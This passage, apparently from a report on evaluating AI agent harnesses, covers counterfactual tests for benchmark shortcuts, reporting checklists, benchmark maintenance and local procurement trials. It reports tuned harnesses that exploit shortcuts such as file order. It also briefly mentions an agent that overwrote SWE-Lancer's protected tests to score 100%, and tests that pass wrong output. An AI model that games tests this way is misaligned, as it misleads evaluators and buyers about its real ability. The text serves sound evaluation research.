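These guarantees depend on conditions that a real benchmark can't be shown to meet. Checking that the archived changes together remove every shortcut would require already knowing all the shortcuts. The stopping result also assumes that the challenger finds the most damaging valid change, but in practice CHASE measures two of eight suggestions.

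The sampling allowances are also very large. With 76 final questions, two benchmark versions in the archive and 97.5% confidence, the allowance for lost gain is 73 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 16,000 questions. With 24 fresh questions, the theory requires a confirmation threshold above 140 points, but the experiment used 7.5. The theorems give a reason to expect the procedure to work with very large benchmarks, but they don't certify any of the harnesses in the experiments.

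### Syn-Ledger, where the shortcuts are known

To measure lost gain against a benchmark that really has no known shortcut, Zhu and colleagues built one themselves. Syn-Ledger has 320 arithmetic tasks about invented ledgers. Each task comes with two evidence files and ten distractors, such as records for the wrong period, superseded versions and cancelled drafts. Five features of the files help to separate evidence from distractors:

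| Feature | Form that marks evidence | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Short and early in the alphabet | Longer and later |
| Folder | Near the top level | Deeper |
| Search results | Near the top for broad searches | Further down |
| Position of the key records | In the first part of the file | In the second part |
| File format | A table with a fixed column order | Comma-separated or labelled values |

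In the original version, seven in eight evidence files have the marked form of any given feature, compared with half of the distractors. In the neutral version, every combination of features appears equally often in evidence files and distractors. Both versions have the same ledger records and answers.

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with Meta-Harness, Harness Compass and HarnessEvolve. HarnessEvolve is an automatic tuning method that compares failed attempts with worked solutions and rejects edits that lower the score too much on recent tasks. The table shows scores on 208 final tasks, in percent, and gains in percentage points.

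| Harness | Original | Neutral | Gain on original | Gain on neutral | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89 | 15.22 | | | |
| Meta-Harness | 82.05 | 19.87 | 0.16 | 4.65 | −4.49 |
| Harness Compass | 80.45 | 14.74 | −1.44 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | 11.70 | 3.04 | 8.65 |
| CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | 5.29 | 23.08 | −17.79 |

The starting harness lost 67 points although nobody had tuned it, probably because the limits on the agent are tight. It can open files only six times per task, and each opening shows three of a file's six records, so reading all twelve files would take 24 openings. In the original version, the evidence tends to turn up early in the search and in the first half of the file. In the neutral version, an agent is much more likely to run out of openings before it finds the evidence. The change would make little difference to a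 clerk who could open as many files as necessary.

HarnessEvolve's score fell by 75 points, but the starting harness's score also fell by most of that amount. HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness shrank by 8.65 points, with a 95% interval from 2.40 to 14.90.

CHASE's lost gain is negative because the starting harness left 85 points to gain on the neutral version but only 18 on the original. A fairer comparison is the share of the starting harness's failures that each method eliminated. CHASE eliminated 29% on the original and 27% on the neutral version, so by this measure it improved about equally on both. HarnessEvolve's share fell from 65% to 4%. On either measure, most of HarnessEvolve's gain depended on the five features.

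### OfficeQA and the renamed field

The OfficeQA results are harder to interpret because nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real benchmark. The proposer's first harness included instructions for the model to track units and check its calculations. It also loosened the search so that a passage could match any of the search terms instead of all of them. This harness scored 8.16 points higher than the starting one on the 49 tuning questions.

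The challenger suspected that the harness relied on where units and notes usually appear. In the Treasury bulletins, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. The challenger suggested collecting all of a table's notes above it. The resulting change turned the gain of 8.16 points into a loss of 5.10 points.

However, the program that made the change only put the unaltered text of each search result inside a new data field labelled as table context. It didn't move any notes. Zhu and colleagues later moved the notes as well, with no further measurable effect on the harness's score. The experiment therefore shows that the score is sensitive to how the search tool packages its results, but it doesn't support the theory about units. None of the harness's edits refers to that field, so it isn't clear why the gain reversed.

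The reversal also involves a small number of answers. With two runs of each question, the tuned harness had 8 more successes out of 98 than the starting one before the change and 5 fewer after it. The 24 fresh questions, where the lost gain was 14 points, are better evidence.

In the second round, CHASE rejected a new harness that gained 15.31 points in the original format and 9.18 in the changed one, because the lost gain of 6.12 points was over its limit of 5. The harness that it eventually chose had gained only 4.08 points in the original format and nothing in the changed one. These scores are from the tuning questions and are quite noisy, but they show a flaw in the rule, which can reject a harness for losing part of a large gain even when that harness is better in both formats.

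The final results, in percent, include a separate set of 90 OfficeQA questions about a different collection of documents.

| Harness | 76 sealed questions, original format | Same questions, changed format | 90 questions on other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 63.6 | 64.5 | 29.3 |
| Harness Compass | 64.0 | 62.3 | 26.3 |
| HarnessEvolve | 69.3 | 67.1 | 24.1 |
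| CHASE | 68.9 | 68.0 | 30.4 |

HarnessEvolve has the best original score on the sealed questions and the worst score on the other documents. It leads CHASE by one answer out of 228 on the sealed questions, but trails it by 6.3 points on the other documents, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6. CHASE leads the starting harness by 3.3 points on those documents, with an interval that includes zero.

The counterfactual test would not have predicted HarnessEvolve's poor result on the other documents. Its gain over the starting harness was 1.3 points in the original format and 2.6 in the changed one, so changing the format did not reduce the gain. The poor result had nothing to do with the renamed field. A team that passes a counterfactual test therefore still has to test on new documents and organisations.

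*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for code. It used Meta-Harness to tune a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The score rose on those tasks but fell from 73.2% to 69.0% on DeepSWE, a different programming benchmark. There, the tuned harness gained 12.7 points on tasks that had previously failed but lost 16.8 on tasks that had previously succeeded. Both the tasks and the protocol differed between the benchmarks, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

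Counting repairs and breakages separately is useful in any of these comparisons, especially when the starting system is strong. At a starting score of 73.2%, there are 2.7 times as many successes as failures, so a tuned harness that repairs 40% of the failures will still lower the score if it breaks more than 15% of the successes.

### FinanceBench and SWE-Bench Pro

On FinanceBench, the damaging change was a false field in the search tool's output, which marked the boundary of each result as moved by ten lines although the text and line numbers were unchanged. This removed 9.78 points of one harness's gain on fresh questions. On the 45 final questions, CHASE had the best score in both versions, but its gain over the starting harness was only 1.3 points in the original version, with an interval from −4.9 to 7.6.

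The FinanceBench results are more informative about ordinary overfitting. Meta-Harness's chosen version scored 84.4% on the 30 tuning questions, compared with 81.1% for the starting harness. On the final questions, it scored 9.8 points below the starting harness, and this shortfall appeared without any change of protocol.

For programming, Zhu and colleagues used 51 hard tasks from a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. The challenger put the problem description between tags and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48.

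Only 21 tasks were left for this final test. With five runs of each task, HarnessEvolve's advantage fell from 9 successes out of 105 to 4. The intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero in both formats, so the experiment doesn't establish that CHASE is better.

The search also produced contradictory evidence. On the ten tasks where the challenger looked for damaging changes, this change increased the tuned harness's gain by 16 points. On the ten confirmation tasks, the same change reduced the same harness's gain by 16 points and so entered the archive. Ten tasks are evidently too few to tell whether a change does harm.

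On both of these benchmarks and on OfficeQA, the comparison also favours CHASE for a reason unrelated to sample size. CHASE's harness was tuned to withstand the archived changes, while the other methods were not tested on them until the final evaluation. Scores on other documents are therefore a fairer comparison, as are scores under a change that Zhu and colleagues kept out of the tuning. When they reversed the order of columns in OfficeQA's tables, CHASE's final harness no longer beat the starting one, though it had been ahead by only 2 answers out of 228.

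### When a fixed format is part of the job

Real organisations also have fixed formats. If an insurer's claims software always returns search results with the same field names, a harness that depends on those names will work there. Calling that dependence a shortcut would penalise the team for adapting its product to the customer's software.

Zhu and colleagues let a harness adapt to what the task requires and what the deployment setting guarantees, but count reliance on other patterns as a shortcut. Writing "Answer: C" so that a scoring program can read it is adaptation, while choosing C because correct answers are often there is a shortcut. They accept that if an organisation guarantees a field's name and nesting, a harness may rely on them and the challenger should not change them. But the OfficeQA experiment changed both, so whether the reversal from 8.16 to −5.10 reveals a fault depends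 on whether future users will have the same search tool. The false clue on FinanceBench is open to a similar objection, since it is usually sensible to believe what a tool reports about its own output.

Formatting can be equally hard to separate from the task itself. In *OfficeQA Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly from the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 answered 36.1%. When Databricks first converted the documents to structured text with its own software, the scores were 54.1% and 56.4%, which put GPT-5.4 ahead. The conversion kept nearly all the facts, though it left out charts. But many of the PDFs are scans of old printed pages, and reading them is part of the task for anyone with a similar archive. A company with clean digital files could treat the conversion as a change of format.

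Before it sees any results, the team should list what it expects to be the same at every organisation its claim covers, and keep those things fixed. File numbers, search order and the writing style of the distractors will rarely belong on the list.

### A version for a small team

A team without an automatic challenger can script a handful of changes and run them in a few days. It needs frozen copies of the starting and tuned systems, and tasks it didn't use for tuning.

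For a benchmark with generated distractors, the most important change is to replace them with new ones from a different generator, which the team has never used in tuning. CHASE can't make this change, because its checks forbid any change to the documents' contents. The new generator could be a model from another company, or people who know the work. Each new distractor should be of the same kind as the one it replaces, for instance one superseded policy for another, since some kinds mislead far more often than others. The instructions should also forbid anything that would make a different answer correct, as Lee and colleagues' prompt for near-miss documents does.

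Even so, the new distractors may be harder or easier than the originals. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark about young children's nonverbal behaviour, has questions with one wrong option written by a human expert and two generated by Qwen3-VL-32B. The expert's option accounted for 22% of the errors, and each generated option accounted for 39% on average. Qwen models were no better than others at avoiding the generated options. But these models hadn't been tuned on the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show what a system would learn from patterns in one generator's distractors.

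Next, the team shuffles the file numbers, folders and search order, and separately swaps the file formats. It should make one kind of change at a time. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) examined 16 ways to rewrite benchmark questions without changing their meaning. A method that combined several edits scored 0.686 for fidelity to the original on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, so the result was substantially a different benchmark. Making changes separately also lets the team see which one lowered the scores.

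The team then varies the ratio of distractors to evidence, for example by doubling the distractors, in case the harness is tuned to a certain number. Finally, it removes all the distractors. Databricks did something close to this by giving agents only the pages they needed. With converted text, Opus 4.6 rose from 54.1% to 66.9% and GPT-5.4 from 56.4% to 65.4%. Each model still failed about a third of the questions, so searching through irrelevant pages was only part of the difficulty.

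Before running the systems, someone who hasn't seen the answers should solve a sample of the changed tasks by hand. A new distractor may contain a second valid answer, or a script may have cut off a line needed for the answer. Databricks had a new annotator answer each of its questions from the source pages, and a third person reviewed any disagreement. Databricks later examined questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers, and reworded the question or corrected the reference answer where necessary. A small team can do the same with 30 tasks, but even if it finds no faults, the true share of faulty tasks could still be as high as 10%. The team should also record how many distractors it rejects and why.

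Here are invented results for 180 insurance tasks, with scores in percent.

| Version of the benchmark | Starting system | Tuned system | Gain | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 25 | |
| Original, run again | 56 | 79 | 23 | 2 |
| Distractors from a new generator | 51 | 73 | 22 | 3 |
| File numbers and order shuffled | 50 | 63 | 13 | 12 |
| File formats swapped | 54 | 78 | 24 | 1 |
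| Twice as many distractors | 46 | 69 | 23 | 2 |
| No distractors | 74 | 86 | 12 | 13 |

The second row is a control in which nothing changed, and the gain still moved by 2 points, so the team shouldn't draw conclusions from losses of 1 to 3 points elsewhere. To get an interval, the team calculates the lost gain for each of the 180 tasks and takes the standard error of those values. If their standard deviation is 0.6, the interval is about ±9 points. The 12-point loss from shuffling is then probably real for these insurers, but because it stands out among the several versions tried, the team should repeat that version on new tasks before relying on the size of the loss.

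The last row has to be read differently because, without distractors, neither a rule about file numbers nor a real ability to recognise the right policy gives any advantage. The loss of 13 points therefore suggests only that about half of the original gain came from picking out the evidence. The other 12 points must come from something else, perhaps from applying the policies more accurately.

Shuffling the files erased almost as much of the gain as removing the distractors did. So most of the system's improvement at picking out evidence probably depended on file numbers and order, and the team should check the harness for a rule about either. The team shouldn't discard the whole harness, because the tuned system still beats the starting one by 13 points when the files are shuffled.

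## Reporting the result and reading someone else's

A team that has tested its system on new organisations and with changed distractors knows far more about the system than an average score shows. Readers often see only the average, in a sentence such as "our system solves 60% of enterprise workflows". A good report puts the most important limits next to the score and gives the rest in a form readers can check.

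### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the 60% comes from 180 tasks, 60 from each of three insurers. The data might support this sentence instead: "The system correctly settled 60% of 180 household claims from three British insurers (72%, 60% and 48%). At a fourth insurer, left out of all tuning, it settled 9 of 20."

The new version replaces "enterprise workflows" with one kind of work at one kind of firm, and "solves" with an outcome that somebody can check. It also makes clear that 60% is a share of the test's tasks. That figure would be a share of the insurers' workload only if the team had drawn the tasks at random from that workload.

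The full report needs more detail. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 3 British household insurers that volunteered, 60 tasks each | To judge whether their own firm is similar |
| Score at each one | 72%, 60%, 48% | An average hides the weakest result |
| Interval | ±7 points for more tasks from these three; ±30 for the average over similar insurers | The smaller figure says nothing about other firms |
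| Distractors | 9 per evidence file: 4 similar cases, 3 old policies, 2 unrelated letters, all written by one model | Some kinds mislead more than others, and one generator may leave patterns |
| Simple rules | Doing nothing passes 5%; reading only the newest file passes 15% | To see how much of the score requires little understanding |
| Tuning | Two engineers, 14 rounds, on 60 other tasks from the same insurers; final tasks scored once | More rounds give more chances to fit the benchmark |
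| Starting system | 45% on the same 180 tasks | To calculate the gain from tuning |
| Left-out organisation | Fourth insurer: 9 of 20 tasks, compared with 7 for the starting system | To see whether the gain carries over |
| Changed distractors | Gain falls from 15 points to 9 | To see how much may depend on shortcuts |
| Claims not made | Other insurance, other countries, any comparison with staff | To stop readers from stretching the result |

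The fourth insurer's gain of two tasks is too small to show whether tuning helped there. The team should publish it anyway, because other teams can add their own results from more insurers.

Simple rules can score surprisingly well. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, and it would score 40% if it also copied the whole database into its reply. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, recommends running a trivial agent before publication and removing any task family it solves. Builders who do this should report what they removed, because the remaining tasks may cover less of the work.

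The entry on tuning should also say whether the people who built the system helped build the test, as Microsoft's researchers did for FORCE-Bench.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, describe the limits of their claims in unusual detail. Their benchmark has 128 invented office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They warn against basing procurement on its scores because they have no human results for comparison. They ran each system once, so they make no claim about variation between runs. They also disclose that their employer, Iterate.ai, chose all twelve families of scenarios without surveying other companies. Their intervals cover other tasks that the same process might have produced, but not enterprise work in general.

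### What the checklists cover

Researchers published several reporting formats in 2025 and 2026, so benchmark builders don't have to invent one. None of the five compared here includes the number of organisations or how the distractors were made among its main items.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 13 items on reporting as well as checks on tasks and scoring. Under the checklist, builders should release at least some of the data and the evaluation code, keep a private test set, and plan regular updates. They should state what ability they measure and whether the score belongs to a model or a whole agent. They should describe known flaws, estimate their effect, report statistical significance and explain how to read the results. They should also report scores for people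 and for a trivial agent. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed ten well-known benchmarks, none met every reporting item.

A team can tick a checklist item without doing it well. The checklist's model answer uses BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. Reviewers had found that about 12% of the BIRD reference answers they checked were wrong. The model answer corrects for this, replacing the leading system's score of 74.9% with an interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. But the correction assumes that whenever a faulty reference answer led to a fail, the system was right. By the same formula, an agent that did nothing and scored 0% would get a corrected score of about 12%. The interval also treats all tasks as independent, so a workflow benchmark could satisfy the item while ignoring how its tasks are grouped. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on fruit-fly genes, handles grouping better by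 resampling whole genes, which keeps related annotations together.

Other formats deal with how a test was run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different harnesses, and an afternoon's reading didn't settle which score to cite. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi rated twelve benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so the exact averages are uncertain. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) has a more detailed form for the harness alone.

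*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page record that separates what a worker must hand over from the part of it that is scored. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest format, based on 52 papers about evaluation.

| Format | What it covers | Organisations | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu, Jin and colleagues | Openness, updates, purpose, flaws, statistics, baselines | No item | No item |
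| One-page record, Hua and colleagues | Activity, setting, required product, part scored | No field | Would fit under "setting" |
| Disclosure audit, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost, failures | No field | No field |
| Harness card, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Seven layers of the harness, from tools to permissions | No field | No field |
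| Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | Design, preparation, execution, later use, publication | No heading | No heading; "gaming" is the closest |

Reuel and colleagues also applied their format to a database of about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, though some of those settings may be in papers that the database doesn't capture. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer will seldom find a second, independent result to compare.

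A team can use any of these formats if it adds entries for organisations and distractors. The one-page record suits a short report, and the harness card can go in an appendix.

### Hidden or open tasks

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends both open data and a private test set. These recommendations are hard to satisfy together, and a builder with only three organisations has little material to divide between public and private sets.

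Hiding a benchmark's tasks makes it harder for developers to tune on the answers and for models to memorise them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for errors or bias. Stenstrom and colleagues keep all 128 of their tasks hidden and accept that this makes the collection "unfalsifiable by the reader". Their company sells enterprise AI and ranks systems that include competitors' products, so readers have good reason to want to see the tasks. The company had also used up its reserve of unseen tasks, so when four of the benchmark's seven parts turned out to be too easy to separate the leading systems, it had no fresh tasks to confirm that finding.

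Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop benchmark-wide shortcuts, like the stock answer in LiveMath. Developers can also learn from hidden tasks if they may submit many versions and see each score. Sometimes the protection fails. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%.

Hiding all of an organisation's tasks makes sense for a workflow benchmark, because developers who see 40 of an insurer's tasks can learn its approval rules even if another 20 are hidden. The builder can instead publish every task from two insurers, along with the method and prompts used to make the distractors, and hide every task from a third. An independent reviewer should inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The builder should also log every submission and release the hidden tasks when it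 retires them.

### Maintaining a benchmark

Developers can tune for years on a benchmark that never changes, and its faults remain. But frequent changes make it hard to tell whether a higher score means a better system or an easier test.

The audit in Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarks as Software*, shows how quickly faults can accumulate. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to exploit it before release. Within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair:

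- In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
- In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 8, the environment caused trouble, for example by allowing too little memory.

Some tasks had more than one fault. Public access helped the audit, which drew on users' reports and records of agents' attempts. The builder of a fully hidden benchmark has much less help finding such faults.

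Buchanan and colleagues automated part of the work. One AI agent collects evidence about a task, another identifies the fault and proposes a repair, and a third runs the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. A person then decides whether to accept the repair. This human decision is essential because only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were on the final list of repaired tasks, and the agents found only 71% of the tasks on that list.

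They then ran 19 agents on the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, so absolute scores and close comparisons depended on the version. The overall order changed little, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings. On one task, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the tests accepted valid solutions. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because a fault in the old version had given credit for wrong output.

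Nobody can reliably convert a score on the old version of a benchmark into a score on the new one. On average, an agent with 50% on the old version would score about 54% on the repaired one, but Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored more than 7 points above the trend. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of changes. A builder should also rerun a few unchanged systems on each new release, preferably including a model with downloadable weights, because no provider can withdraw it.

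Changing the time limit should also count as a new release. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2 under the standard limit, but the gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. The original gap still matters to a buyer who needs quick answers.

Repairing a benchmark removes shortcuts only if somebody looks for them. To limit tuning, the builder of a workflow benchmark could keep 120 tasks fixed for comparison over time and add 60 each year from a new organisation, with new distractors. If a system improves much more than its competitors on the fixed tasks but not on the new ones, its developers may have tuned it on the fixed tasks. The builder can also rerun archived distractor changes with each release.

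Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, favour public regional benchmarks that are "built once, measured forever". They want public institutions to audit AI systems with the same benchmarks that companies use to improve them. This would save expert time, but a company's score on a benchmark it has tuned on is no longer an independent audit. The paper leaves open how to guard against models being trained on published test data and how to update the tests.

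### Questions to ask about someone else's score

A buyer or reviewer can put these questions to the developer:

- How many organisations supplied the tasks, and which of them most resembles ours?
- What was the lowest score at any organisation?
- What must the system get right to pass, and what can it get wrong?
- What would doing nothing, or following a simple rule, have scored?
- Who saw the tasks or the scores during development, and how many versions did they try?
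- Has anyone outside the company tested the system on a new organisation or with new distractors?
- Did the test use the provider, harness, time limit and price now on offer?

The scoring rules are worth reading closely, because a system can sometimes pass without doing the task correctly. Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a system could deliver wrong data and still pass. One task required the system to upload a list of users. Its six tests checked that the script ran and put a non-empty file in the right place, but none compared the file with the original list.

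Hua and colleagues suggest a way to judge such omissions. If the task or the benchmark's claim includes a requirement, the builder should test it or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, the score can stand, but readers shouldn't treat it as a measure of the whole job. For example, paying the right customer is part of settling an insurance claim, but filing the annual accounts isn't.

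The provider matters because identical model weights can perform differently at different hosting companies. Stenstrom and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B through three of them and got scores of 26, 62 and 68. The first provider rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks had thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. They tested each provider only once, so the difference between 62 and 68 could be chance, but a buyer would notice the much lower score of 26.

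If a question is left unanswered, the buyer should assume the score applies only to the tested tasks, though the gap doesn't mean the developer cheated. A reviewer can ask for a narrower title and abstract, and a buyer can ask for a trial.

### Running a local trial

A company can run a useful trial with about 65 of its own tasks:

1. Write down what result would justify buying the system and which errors would rule it out.
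2. Draw the tasks at random from a recent, ordinary month. Include tedious ones and any that staff gave up on.
3. Leave the surrounding records as they are, with their duplicates and outdated files. These are the distractors that the system will face in use.
4. Give the supplier 15 tasks for setting up the system, and keep the other 50 secret until the setup is final.
5. Run the 50 on a copy of the company's software, under the conditions in the proposed contract. Count timeouts and unreadable answers as failures.
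6. Ask people who do this work to score the results without knowing which system produced them. They should also look for changes that nobody requested.
7. Run the current system on the same 50 tasks.

Counting failures properly can change which system looks best. GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth of the eleven systems tested by Stenstrom and colleagues, but would have come first if they had left out responses that failed for technical reasons or ran out of steps.

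If the new system completes 30 of the 50 tasks, its score is 60% ± 14 points. A public benchmark with hundreds of tasks may report a narrower margin, but the trial measures the company's own work. If firms differ as much as the earlier calculation assumed, even a benchmark covering hundreds of other firms could predict this company's pass rate only to within about 20 points. The trial's real uncertainty would be larger than 14 points if the tasks all came from one employee or one difficult customer.

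Comparing the new system with the current one can be more informative than either score alone. Suppose the current system completes 20 tasks. The new one completes 13 that the current one failed and fails 3 that the current one completed, a net gain of 10 tasks, or 20 ± 15 percentage points. That is reasonable evidence that the new system is better for this company, though the improvement could be quite small.

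Fifty tasks can't rule out rare but serious errors. If the system never pays the wrong customer in the trial, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 6%. A company that can't accept that risk should keep a person approving payments, or test many more payments before it removes that check.

The supplier may change the model or harness, so the company should repeat the trial after each major update. It can reuse the 50 tasks if the supplier hasn't seen or stored them. Otherwise, it should draw new ones from a more recent month.
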